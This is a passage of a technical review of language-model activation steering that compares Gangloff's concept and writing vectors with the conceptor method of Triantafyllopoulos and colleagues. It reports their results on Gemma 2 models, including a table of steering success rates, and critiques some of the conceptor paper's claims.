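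Steering changed the text a little when the concept was already relevant. In the smaller model, steering at a strength of 0.55 raised the frequency of the general concept's name from 0.51 to 0.73 per 100 words, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.33. For unrelated questions, such as how many seconds there are in a week, steering at a strength of 0.3 shifted the readout in the right direction for 36 of 53 concepts, but the concept's name appeared at most once per 10,000 words.

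### Reading a concept and writing its name

Gangloff explains the gap by comparing each concept vector with a writing vector, the direction that most raises the score of the concept's name. The writing vector comes from the Jacobian lens. Leaving normalisation aside, it is

w = Jᵀ γ(name)

where J is the lens matrix for the layer and γ(name) is the name's unembedding vector. Adding a concept vector with strength α moves the hidden state along w by α times the cosine similarity of the two vectors. For mathematical concepts, the median similarity was only 0.01 to 0.02, so a strength of 0.5 moves the state by 0.005 to 0.01. For emotions, the average was 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.09 in the larger one, which makes the same push several times stronger.

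Steering's effect on the output followed the same pattern. Gangloff ranked all tokens by how much steering raised their probability. The names of emotions had a median rank between 20 and 60, while technical mathematical names ranked in the thousands or tens of thousands.

Gangloff used only the first token of multi-token names, so the writing vector for "vector space" promotes "vector", which could also begin "vector field". Only 15 of the 136 mathematical names were single tokens, compared with 43 of the 48 emotion names.

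For single-token names alone, the study did count how often a concept vector was closer to the writing vector of its own name than to those of 11 other concepts. In the larger model, this was true for 78% of emotions and 28% of mathematical concepts, where chance is 8%. The length of the names therefore can't explain the whole gap. But this test compared vectors without steering the model, so it doesn't show whether multi-token names are harder to steer towards.

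Gangloff suggests that the difference comes from the words that follow. The tone of an emotional text affects almost every word, while the next word of a mathematical text is often a connecting word such as "therefore", whatever the concept. This would explain why emotion vectors also influence writing, but nobody has tested it.

The choice of token again matters for reading. The original concept vectors, which averaged activations at the last tokens of whole texts, were close to chance at identifying whether an object belongs to a structure, such as whether the integers form an abelian group. Gangloff then computed a new vector from direct questions, using the last token of the object's name. It separated members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89, so the model did represent the relation that the original vectors missed.

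### Steering with several directions

If a concept takes up more than one dimension, a single vector may leave out part of it. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, use a matrix called a conceptor instead. They collect hidden states from texts on both sides of a contrast, such as positive and negative reviews, and compute their correlation matrix R. The conceptor is

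C = R (R + a⁻² I)⁻¹

The parameter a controls how much of the hidden state h the conceptor C keeps. Along a direction where the hidden states have average squared size σ, C multiplies the component of h by σ/(σ + a⁻²). With a = 1, it keeps 90% of the component when σ is 9, 50% when σ is 1, and 9% when σ is 0.1. To steer, the method replaces h with either a scaled version of Ch or a mixture of h and Ch.

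Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested steering on sentiment, political leaning and depression in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each of 500 new prompts, automatic classifiers judged whether the steered text expressed the concept more strongly than the unsteered text. The table gives the share of prompts for which it did, with the smaller model first. Random changes to the text would give about 50%.

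| Method | Sentiment | Political leaning | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptor | 68% / 72% | 53% / 60% | 54% / 57% |
| Adding the average hidden state | 56% / 61% | 50% / 51% | 47% / 55% |
| Adding the average minus a neutral average | 56% / 56% | 50% / 48% | 50% / 55% |

The conceptor scored highest in all six cases, but its advantage was clear mainly for sentiment. The baselines are also weaker than usual. Unlike an ordinary difference of means, the method in the last row averages positive and negative texts together and subtracts unrelated sentences. It therefore steers towards emotional language in general, which is the goal of this test but not the usual purpose of a steering vector.

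Conceptors can also produce degenerate text less often than both additive methods, but only when Ch is mixed with the original hidden state instead of replacing it. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues counted a setting as degenerate if its answers were on average more than twice as long as normal, which usually meant repetition. With mixing, 13% of settings were degenerate, compared with 30% and 58% for the additive methods. Replacing the hidden state completely typically steered more strongly, but 38% of settings were degenerate.

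It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from representing the concept better. In the Gemma models, the conceptors kept the equivalent of 196 to 198 directions, and the maximum was 200 because there were 200 training sentences. They thus preserved nearly everything the sentences shared or differed in, including grammar and topic. Comparing them with a conceptor built from 200 unrelated sentences would show how much of the effect is specific to sentiment.

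Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also argue that conceptors can do anything that adding a vector can, because the directions conceptors keep include the difference between the two sides. This doesn't follow, because a conceptor only rescales and mixes what is already in the hidden state. If the hidden state is (0, 1) and the conceptor keeps 90% of the first coordinate and 10% of the second, the result is (0, 0.1). Adding the vector (1, 0) would introduce the missing first coordinate, which rescaling can't do because that coordinate starts at zero.

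Conceptors have a clearer advantage for combining concepts. In a multiple-choice test, one conceptor kept directions related to abortion while suppressing those related to LGBTQ rights. Answers about abortion alone rose from an average probability of 20% to 27%, and answers about LGBTQ rights alone fell from 31% to 22%. All of these concepts are broad topics or attitudes, so the experiments don't show whether several directions would help with a specific multi-token name.
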